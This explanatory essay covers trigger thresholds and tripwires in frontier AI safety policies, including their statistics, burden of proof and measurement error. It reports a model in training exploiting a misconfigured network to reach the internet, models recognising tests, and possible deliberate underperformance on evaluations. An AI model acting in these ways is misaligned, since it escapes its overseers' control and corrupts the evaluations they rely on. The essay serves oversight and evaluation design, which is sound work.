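# Trigger Thresholds for AI Evaluations and the Reliability of Tripwires That Rarely Fire

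## What a trigger threshold is and the ways it can fail

A trigger threshold is a level on some measurement of an AI system that a developer or regulator sets in advance, with a commitment about what happens if a result crosses it. The developer may have to stop training, delay a release, or add stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted nine policies that define levels of ability that call for new precautions, and eight that give conditions for halting development.

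Most of these rules concern catastrophes that have not happened, such as a model helping an amateur build a biological weapon. The people who wrote them therefore expect the most burdensome ones to trigger rarely, and a rule that rarely triggers gives its owner few chances to find out whether it works.

### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. A responsible scaling policy states how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted such a policy the same month and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. In October, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft that policy, called the idea "evaluation-gated scaling". He explained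 in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that a laboratory may build a more capable model only if a set of test results allows it.

Trigger thresholds were attractive for political as much as technical reasons. People who expect dangerous AI within two years and people who think it will never arrive can agree to the same rule, because the second group expects the rule to burden them very little. METR made this argument but cautioned that nobody could be sure of building measurements that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

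The phrase "if-then commitments" came into use soon afterwards. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on companies to name the safety measures they would take if their models showed particular dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original policies, wrote a primer on such commitments for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. He described them as taking the form that if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. Three months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidates for X, including the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research itself. He observed that companies had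 published their own candidates with little explanation of how they chose them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks. Lawmakers have also adopted the approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers. Company policies have been less likely to retain the promise to stop than the promise to test.

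### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a developer fears that some future model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Nobody can observe that ability directly without letting the model try, so the developer writes 200 hacking exercises and tests every new model on them at fixed points during training. If a model solves at least 60% of the exercises at two successive points, the developer stops training until an outside team has reviewed the case.

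The dangerous condition is the ability to break in unaided. The indicator is the share of exercises solved, which is measured as a stand-in for the danger, and a reading is the result for one model at one time. The threshold is 60%. The persistence requirement, which many triggers lack, is that two readings in a row must meet the threshold. The response is to stop. "Trigger" here means the whole rule, and "tripwire" means a trigger that sets off a costly response and that its designers expect to fire rarely.

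A complete rule also includes a condition for ending the response. In a hypothetical example from a reader's comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, scaling stops when a model scores above 20 on one test for deception and resumes only after it scores below 10 on a different, more conservative test. Hubinger thought a bare call for a pause lacked such a resumption condition.

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability in words, and is easily confused with the test score used to detect that ability. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the company's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. That description doesn't include a test score, so somebody has to decide which exercises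 represent this ability and how many a model must solve.

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer illustrates how far a test can be from the danger it is meant to detect. The ideal test for bioweapons risk would recruit people with some time and money but no expertise, give them basic equipment and the AI model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that test, developers use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, or questions about biology and chemistry, which are even cheaper and much easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests probably can't do the real task either, but passing them doesn't show that it can.

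Critics say that thresholds can be too vague or too precise. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that companies' thresholds are too loose to work as triggers, because reasonable observers could disagree about a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance". The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) worried that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, for instance as a benchmark score, the further it drifts from the risk it was meant to capture. The study calls this the specification problem. Both complaints seem right, and no wording avoids both. Benchmark scores have the advantage that outsiders can check them. Most companies still rely mainly on verbal thresholds, though METR singles out xAI and Magic as exceptions for their heavy use of benchmark scores. Microsoft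 defends its verbal thresholds as more flexible while the science is young.

### What developers measure

The invented example uses a capability test, which measures what a model can do when it tries. Hubinger distinguishes this from a safety evaluation, which measures what a model would try to do. In 2023, he thought only capability tests could be made reliable.

Behaviour monitors, a different sort of indicator, check a model's actions and written reasoning while it works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most of the company's internal and external uses of its frontier models. OpenAI's training work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A capability test yields a few readings per model, while a monitor can yield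 thousands a day. At 10,000 readings a day, one false alarm per thousand readings means ten false alarms a day.

An advantage of training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is that a developer knows it before the model exists. But it is a crude guide to what the model will be able to do. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano suggested that governments might limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models grows, to give society time to adapt and reduce the risk of surprises.

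That proposal concerns a change from one model to the next, and other indicators measure such changes in test results. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. OpenAI treats perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI also published figures on how perplexity has changed across its own models. Such a trend could warn of a sudden jump that no single score would reveal, though OpenAI conceded that measures of intelligence do not show whether people can control a model.

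### Halting and escalating

A trigger can halt an activity or lead to escalation, which means passing the case to closer review or bringing in stronger safeguards. The written rules mostly call for escalation, though people discussing triggers in public tend to assume a halt.

OpenAI's policy has two main levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold, it said the consequence was stronger safeguards. In November the company gave the same rating to a more specialised model and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Reaching the top level therefore raises the safeguards required,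 and leads to a halt only if they are not ready. Karnofsky's formula has the same structure. The same evaluation result can therefore delay an unprepared company by months but a well-prepared one very little.

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured part of the company's network and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The incident prompted this halt without any capability score having crossed a threshold.

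How many false alarms a developer can tolerate from a trigger depends on the response it sets off. A sensitive trigger makes sense if the response is a second round of testing, because a false alarm wastes a few days of staff time. If the response is to end a large training run, the developer will want to be much surer that the result is correct, and will be tempted to dispute it.

### Four outcomes and three rates

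On any reading, a trigger either fires or does not fire, and the danger is either present or absent. In the hacking example, suppose that one reading is now enough to fire the trigger, rather than two in a row, and that the developer has tested 100 models once each. Suppose also, unrealistically, that someone knows which models were dangerous.

| | Danger present (10 models) | Danger absent (90 models) |
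|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires (17)** | Detection: 8 | False alarm: 9 |
| **Trigger silent (83)** | Miss: 2 | Correct silence: 81 |

The detection rate is the probability that the trigger fires on a reading when the danger is present, here 8 in 10, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the probability that the trigger fires when the danger is absent, here 9 in 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of examined cases in which the danger is present, here 10 in 100.

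Each of the first two rates is calculated from a single column of the table, so neither depends on how many dangerous models there are. A false alarm rate of 10% therefore doesn't mean that nine alarms in ten are true, though it is easy to misread it that way. In the table, fewer than half of the alarms are true, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

People also use "base rate" for something quite different, namely how often the rule would have fired on past data. A better name for that is the historical firing rate. In the example it is 17%, against a base rate of 10%, and the two are connected as follows:

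firing rate = (base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the firing rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17. A developer can quickly calculate this rate from old test scores, but it depends on three unknowns: the share of models that are dangerous, the share of those that the trigger catches, and the false alarm rate. Many combinations of the three give the same result. The trigger would have fired just as often if none of the 100 models had been dangerous and the false alarm rate had been 17%. So a historical firing rate shows how disruptive a rule would have been, but not how common the danger was or how good the rule is at finding it.

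### Triggers that carry no information

If the developer lowers the threshold to zero, every model crosses it, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%. No model can cross a threshold of 101%, so it would produce no false alarms and no detections. In both cases the developer knows the result before running the test and learns nothing about the model by running it.

A trigger is informative only if it fires at different rates for dangerous and harmless models. In the table, an alarm is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one (80% against 10%), so one is a reason to worry more. If the rates are equal, whatever their level, the result should not change anyone's opinion of the model. A trigger that always fires may still do some good, because every model then gets the stronger safeguards, but the developer could require those safeguards without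 running the test.

A trigger that has never fired may be unable to fire, or its threshold may never have been reached. Its record is the same in both cases, just as a smoke alarm in a house that has never had a fire stays silent whether or not it has a battery.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose a trigger is set to fire when a model solves 60% of the hacking exercises, and the newest model solves 35%. The trigger may not have fired because the model is harmless. Or the threshold may be too high, because a model becomes dangerous at 30%. The detector may also be broken, so that the 35% does not reflect what the model can do.

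A detector can fail because the testers used poor instructions or denied the model a tool that a real attacker would give it. Karnofsky warns in his primer that a model which seems to lack an ability may show it after different prompting or further training. Bengio and colleagues concluded more generally that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", and they asked for large safety margins in any decision that depends on a model not having crossed a threshold.

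People disagree about how serious this problem is. Hubinger held that developers could already make capability tests reliable through careful engineering and fine-tuning, which is extra training to draw out an ability. A commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* called that an overstatement. The commenter argued that when the danger is misuse, testers would need to draw out abilities as well as any method users later invent, and they cannot know whether they have done so.

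A newer problem is that the model may recognise the test. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that researchers examining Astra found it could tell it was being tested around half the time. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A low score on a capability test could also be weak evidence, if the model had some reason to do badly. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 30% would correct one that was too high, but would not help with a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test.

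## How the line is chosen

A developer worried about biological weapons has to translate that worry into a test score. It starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. From that, it describes the dangerous ability, picks a test to stand in for it, finds out how people score on the test, and sets a cut-off. Each step rests on an assumption, and some of these assumptions are much shakier than others.

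### From a threat to a score

Karnofsky's threat model for amateur weapon-makers starts from the claim that someone with the right expertise could plausibly make certain weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it that way. But an AI model that advised as well as a human expert would in effect give an expert to everyone with access to it. The argument assumes that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle for amateurs. Karnofsky adds that the risk also depends on society's defences, such as controls on DNA synthesis, and that people were still testing whether even a human expert could coach a novice remotely.

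Companies also decide which threats get a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the harm must be measurable, a threat that nobody can yet test for gets no threshold, however severe. OpenAI puts such areas on a separate list for research.

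The next step is to describe the ability. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This wording assumes that people will agree on what counts as significant. If a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, reasonable people could disagree about whether the help was significant.

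Nobody can test that ability directly, so suppose the developer writes 100 questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. This assumes that a model able to answer the questions could also guide a person through the work. Real proxies can require bigger assumptions. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A model that was dangerous only in chemistry would be detected only if its biology scores were also high.

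The developer then gives the questions to specialists, who average 55 out of 100. Using them as a baseline assumes that a model with the same score would be as useful an adviser. But a specialist who scores 55 also has skills that the questions don't test, such as recognizing from a photograph that a culture has gone bad, and a model with the same score might lack those skills. The comparison can also understate a model's usefulness because a model, unlike a specialist, can advise thousands of people at once.

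The developer puts the cut-off at 55 because that is what specialists score. The number is convenient, but there is no reason to think the risk jumps between 54 and 55.

The proxy test is the weakest of these steps because nobody can run the only experiment that would directly check whether good answers translate into working weapons. A developer can improve a baseline by recruiting more specialists, and can at least debate a threat model in public. Any error in the test also affects the baseline and the cut-off.

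### What the two kinds of error cost

Setting the line at the specialists' average also leaves out how often the trigger would be wrong and how much each error would matter. Decision theory has a standard way to include both.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and that dangerous models average 60 on the 100 questions while harmless ones average 40. Within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of models score within 10 points of their group's average.

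Firing the trigger is a mistake if the model is harmless, and staying silent is a mistake if it is dangerous. For a given score, firing has the lower expected cost when

probability of danger × cost of a miss > probability of safety × cost of a false alarm

Both probabilities depend on the score. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that score is from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. The odds before the test are base rate / (1 − base rate). Putting these into the first inequality and rearranging gives the rule:

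fire when likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With the two bell curves above, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(0.2 × (x − 50)). It equals 1 at a score of 50, halfway between the averages, and doubles about every 3.5 points. The line therefore belongs at

threshold = 50 + 5 × ln(right-hand side of the rule)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9 and the line is near 61. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the right-hand side is 0.45 and the line is near 46. The table compares these two lines with the specialists' average. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

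| Line | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms per 1,000 models | Misses per 1,000 models | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 (equal costs) | 2% | 46% | 16 | 54 | about 1,095 |
| 55 (specialists' average) | 7% | 69% | 60 | 31 | about 677 |
| 46 (a miss costs 20 times as much) | 27% | 92% | 247 | 8 | about 408 |

The line at 61 is above the average score of dangerous models and misses more than half of them. It would be the right choice if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, because harmless models are so much more common. If a miss is 20 times worse, the best line is 46, even though nearly three in four alarms there are false. A high proportion of false alarms is therefore not in itself evidence that a trigger was set badly.

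A ratio of 20 is plausible. Suppose missing a dangerous model carries a 5% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, and a false alarm delays a release at a cost of $250 million. The expected cost of the miss is $5 billion, 20 times the cost of the false alarm. A company that counted only its own losses would get a smaller ratio, because most victims of a catastrophe such as a pandemic would be neither its customers nor its shareholders.

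Strictly, the loss from a miss is the harm that the response would have prevented, minus the burden of the response itself. If the planned safeguards would stop only half of the harm, the ratio falls by at least half and the line rises by about 3.5 points or more. The response also affects the loss from a false alarm. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The original policy had included a commitment to pause if those protections were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic now promises delay only in particular scenarios, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. This weaker commitment reduces the loss from a false alarm, so under the formula, the company can set a lower line than before.

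### When nobody knows the costs

Nobody knows how many models are dangerous, and any figure for the harm from a hypothetical pandemic is a guess. Karnofsky accepts that threat modelling will never be as rigorous as one would like and that judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance will play a large part. A formula that needs both numbers might therefore seem useless or, worse, lend false precision to a guess.

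The formula alone cannot determine where the line belongs, but it can settle some disagreements. One person may think that 10% of models are dangerous and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, while another thinks that only 1% are dangerous but that a miss is 200 times as bad. The formula puts their lines at 46.0 and 46.5, because only the combination of the two numbers matters and the tenfold differences nearly cancel out.

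The formula can also show what a chosen line implies about how bad each error is. With a base rate of 10%, a line at 55 is right only if a miss is about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that picks 55 because the specialists scored 55 has implicitly judged how bad a catastrophe would be, whether or not anyone at the company thought about it. Critics can then ask whether the company would defend the 3.3 figure.

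Better tests make the argument about costs less important. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, moving from equal costs to a ratio of 20 would shift the line only from about 53 to 49. The line at 49 would catch about 99% of dangerous models with a false alarm rate of about 4%. With a standard deviation of 10, the same change in costs shifts the line by 15 points, and no line comes close to those rates.

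The base rate of dangerous models will also change, presumably rising as models improve. At a base rate of 50% and a cost ratio of 20, the line drops to 35, which is below the average score of harmless models. The trigger then fires on 69% of harmless models, which makes it close to one that fires on every model.

Uncertainty about the curve for dangerous models is a more serious problem than the unknown costs. The developer can estimate the harmless curve from older models if it assumes they were harmless. But it has no scores from models known to be dangerous, so it has to use the specialists' scores instead. If dangerous models really average 50 on the test rather than 60, the line at 46 catches about 66% of them, not 92%, and agreeing on the costs would not reveal this error.

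### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is present

A test is usually much better at identifying dangerous models than at ruling danger out, or the reverse, although the example uses one test for both. An easy test might cover general biology, while a hard one might have novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with the model's help. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would pass the easy test, while 50% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones would pass the hard test. Before either test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%.

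| | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 12% | 0.6% |
| Hard test | 85% | 5% |

Failing the easy test almost rules out the danger, because a model that doesn't know basic biology can hardly coach someone in making a weapon. Passing it is very weak evidence of danger. Passing the hard test is strong evidence of danger, but failing it only halves the original concern.

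Developers have relied mostly on ruling danger out. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. The company said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This puts the burden of proof on those who say the model is safe, which seems right when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

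This approach reassures developers only while models fail the easy tests. Once a model passes them, the developer can no longer use them to rule out danger, but still has little evidence that the model is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a similar problem with its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

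A developer in that position has to treat the model by default as either dangerous until someone rules the danger out or safe until someone demonstrates the danger. OpenAI took the first approach in August 2026, when it paused work on Astra after finding only that the model *might* meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

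### Limit evals

Karnofsky proposed "limit evals" for when easy tests no longer reassure anyone. A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run within about a year. In the case of the amateur weapon-maker, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as producing the real weapon. For hacking, security experts like those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to try to attack organisations that had agreed to be targets.

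The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for measuring something close to the ability itself instead of setting an exam. To learn how far nuclear weapons could spread, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one without access to classified information.

Doing well on a limit eval still doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may not succeed outside controlled conditions. Karnofsky argues that after a model has done well on one, no practical test remains that could settle whether it is dangerous. The developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that it is and act on that assumption, even if this requires major sacrifices.

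They are also slow and expensive, which makes them a poor fit for a company that releases models every few weeks. OpenAI cites frequent releases as a reason to prefer evaluations it can run at scale, with periodic "deeper dives" to validate them. Karnofsky had a similar approach in mind. Once a team has described the limit eval, it can design cheaper tests of abilities that a model would need in order to pass it. A model that fails a cheaper test would very probably fail the limit eval too, so the team doesn't have to run the limit eval until models start passing the cheaper tests.

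Writing down the limit eval helps with the weakest step in the chain. The team can then at least say what its 100 questions are a proxy for, and critics can look for ways a model could pass the limit eval without being able to answer the questions.

### Safety buffers and alert thresholds

Training continues between tests, so a model that is harmless at one test may become dangerous before the next. A safety buffer deals with this by setting the trigger to fire while the model is still some way short of the dangerous ability.

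Anthropic's 2023 policy set its tests to trigger below the level of concern, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method). Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that barely avoids the trigger at one test would still need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern. By the next test, its effective compute may have grown fourfold, which would leave a buffer of 1.5 times.

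To use such a buffer, the developer must convert effective compute into points on the test. Suppose scores rise 5 points with each doubling. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so the buffer is 13 points and the line drops from 46 to 33. About 76% of harmless models would now set off the trigger, though some of those alarms are intended, because they come from models one training run away from danger. If scores rise only 3 points per doubling, the buffer is 8 points and the line is at 38.

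Anthropic found that it could not do this conversion reliably. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. The 2024 revision dropped the number and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance. Anthropic said that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The change was honest, but it made the buffer harder for outsiders to check.

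Google DeepMind builds its margin into what it calls alert thresholds. The company runs early-warning tests at intervals and sets a score on each one to signal that a model may reach a dangerous level of ability before the next round. A model that crosses the score gets a closer assessment, but crossing it does not mean that the model has the dangerous ability. The example policy published by METR similarly has "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as hazardous ones, and a protocol for early warnings.

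The cost formula explains why two lines are appealing. The developer can set the first line low because it leads only to more testing, and has better evidence by the time a model reaches the second line, which carries heavier requirements. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help) into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint prompted more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, rather than automatically requiring a higher safety standard as the old threshold had.

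A buffer can also cover doubts about the score itself. OpenAI says that if a model might be deliberately underperforming, the company can either find a test method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored had it tried.

### How the developers word their thresholds

The largest developers word their biological thresholds similarly, but the differences would matter in a borderline case. The table compares each developer's threshold for models that help amateurs. Google DeepMind's wording is the 2024 version that Karnofsky quotes, and the company has since revised its framework.

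| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets help** | People with basic technical backgrounds | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A non-expert |
| **How much help** | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly enabling" |
| **What they can then do** | Make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and deploy them | Create known biological or chemical threats | Develop known biological threats |
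| **Compared with what** | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | "Other means" |

OpenAI's wording may soon be out of date too. According to Constantin, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. CNA reports that OpenAI was still applying the old labels in November.

On a literal reading, a model that could help an amateur create a known pathogen but not release it would cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's. The two thresholds also use different baselines. Suppose each new model makes an amateur 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No model would look like a significant step up from its predecessor, but after eight models the chance of success would have more than doubled. This increase would show up against OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline,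 but it might not show up against Anthropic's baseline of "other means" if those include last year's models.

The upper thresholds differ more. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be novel and capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. A model that could make a known pathogen unaided would therefore meet OpenAI's Critical definition without necessarily meeting Anthropic's upper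 one.

The prescribed responses differ more than the definitions. OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to share policy recommendations with governments.

None of these definitions includes a test score, which is typical of the policies that METR surveyed in December 2025. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should judge.

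*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticizes the High biological threshold for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000. If the harm from a miss rises in proportion to the number of novices enabled, the formula moves the line by 46 points on a 100-point test, more than twice the gap between the average scores of harmless and dangerous models.

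## Measurement error close to the line

A test score is only an approximate guide to whether a model has crossed the line, because the same model would score somewhat differently on other tasks of the same kind, or on the same tasks a second time. This matters little for a model far from the line, but it makes it hard for a developer to decide whether a model close to the line has crossed it.

### The standard error of a pass rate

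Suppose a test has 30 tasks, the line is at 50%, and a certain model would pass 60% of all the tasks of this kind that anyone could write. That 60% is its true pass rate, which nobody can observe. The rate on the 30 tasks will vary around it, and the standard error measures by how much:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model's true pass rate is 60% and the evaluation has 30 tasks, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so this model could easily score anywhere from 42% to 78%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

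The formula assumes that the tasks are a random draw from a much larger set, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains. The developer is worried about a general ability, and the 30 tasks are only a sample of it. If the developer cared only about these 30 tasks, the choice of tasks would add no error.

It also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often false. The 30 tasks might be six hacking scenarios with five variants each, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. Miller's correction adds a term for related tasks:

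clustered standard error = √(standard error² + S / n²)

For each pair of different tasks in the same group, one score's difference from the overall average is multiplied by the other's. S is twice the sum of these products. The products are positive when related tasks pass or fail together, so the standard error grows. If the five variants always had the same result, the test would in effect contain six independent tasks, and its standard error would be 20 points. Miller found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on a set of mathematics questions translated into many languages, and tripled it on a reading test with several questions per passage.

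Even the corrected formula is less reliable for small tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and that test sets often draw on only two to ten sources. It also cites Bowyer and colleagues (2025), who found that intervals based on the bell curve are unreliable for tests of a few hundred items or fewer. Many tests for dangerous abilities have fewer items than that.

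Running each task several times helps less than it seems to. Suppose the difficulty of the 30 tasks is spread evenly, from ones the model always fails to ones it always passes. Miller's formula then gives a standard error of 9.1 points with one attempt per task and 5.9 with eight. An analyst who treated the 240 attempts as independent would understate the error as 3.2 points.

### Who has to prove what

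A developer can respond to this uncertainty in three ways while keeping the line at 50%. It can use the score as measured and fire the trigger at 15 or more passes out of 30. It can require evidence of danger and fire only if the score is significantly above 50%. Or it can require evidence of safety and fire unless the score is significantly below 50%.

"Significantly" here means that a model with a true pass rate of exactly 50% would do that well, or that badly, at most 5% of the time. Such a model passes 20 or more tasks 4.9% of the time and 19 or more 10% of the time, so proof of danger requires at least 20 passes. By symmetry, proof of safety requires 10 or fewer, so the trigger fires at 11 or more if safety must be proven. The table gives the exact probability that each rule fires, assuming independent tasks.

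| True pass rate | Face value (15 passes) | Proof of danger (20 passes) | Proof of safety (11 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | under 0.1% | 27% |
| 40% | 18% | 0.3% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 5% | 95% |
| 60% | 90% | 29% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 99% | 73% | over 99.9% |

The model with a true rate of 60% is over the line, but a developer that demands proof of danger will miss it 71% of the time. A developer that demands proof of safety will almost always catch it, but the trigger will also fire on 71% of models whose true rate is 40% and on more than a quarter of those at 30%.

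All three rules have the same written line, but in practice the line is at 67% for a developer that wants proof of danger and 37% for one that wants proof of safety. Raising the written line from 50% to 55% would move the face-value rule's line by two passes, while switching between proof of danger and proof of safety moves the working line by nine. On a test with 300 tasks, the two working lines would be about 55% and 45%, so the choice between them matters less on a larger test.

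The 5% convention comes from science, where it is meant to prevent false discoveries, and it doesn't account for the harm from missing a dangerous model. The formula for placing a line shows how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for each rule to be right. Suppose dangerous models have a true pass rate of 60%, harmless ones have a rate of 40%, and one model in ten is dangerous. Requiring 20 passes is then right only if a false alarm is roughly three to six times as bad as a miss, which is hard to defend when a miss could mean a catastrophe. Requiring 11 is right only if a miss is at least 230 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the best requirement is 15 passes, which happens to be the same as taking the score at face value.

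The burden of proof also affects how good a test the developer will want to build. If the rule requires proof of danger, a small test protects the developer. With 10 tasks, the trigger would fire only if the model passed at least 9, and the model with a true rate of 60% would do that only 5% of the time. Catching that model 90% of the time would take about 210 tasks. If the rule requires proof of safety, a developer that wants to release a harmless model has a reason to add more tasks. This seems to me a strong argument for requiring proof of safety wherever the company being tested also designs the test.

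A trigger based on a jump in score from one model to the next needs an even larger test. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, even when both models answer the same questions.

### When several tests can fire the trigger

Developers usually run more than one test per danger. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, and the trigger fires if any of them crosses its line. The chance that a harmless model passes all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the combined false alarm rate is about 40%.

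The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. To hold the combined rate to 5%, each test can be allowed only about 0.5%. On the 30-task test, it would then take 23 passes to prove danger, and the chance that any one test catches the model with a true rate of 60% would fall from 29% to 4%. Comparisons between models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of many models, corrected for the number of comparisons, and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

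If all ten tests must be positive before the trigger fires, the false alarm rate falls to about one in ten trillion. But the trigger would also miss most dangerous models, because ten tests that each catch 80% of them would all catch the same one only 11% of the time.

Which rule makes sense depends on what the tests measure. If they cover different routes to the same harm, crossing the line on one test is enough to worry about. If they cover steps that an attacker must complete in sequence, a model that fails one step may not be much help, so requiring all of them is reasonable. For ten tests of the same ability, an intermediate rule does far better than requiring either one or all ten. Firing when at least three of the ten cross their lines gives a false alarm rate of 1.2% and a detection rate above 99.9%, as long as the tests are independent.

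### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon shows how these problems look in practice. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

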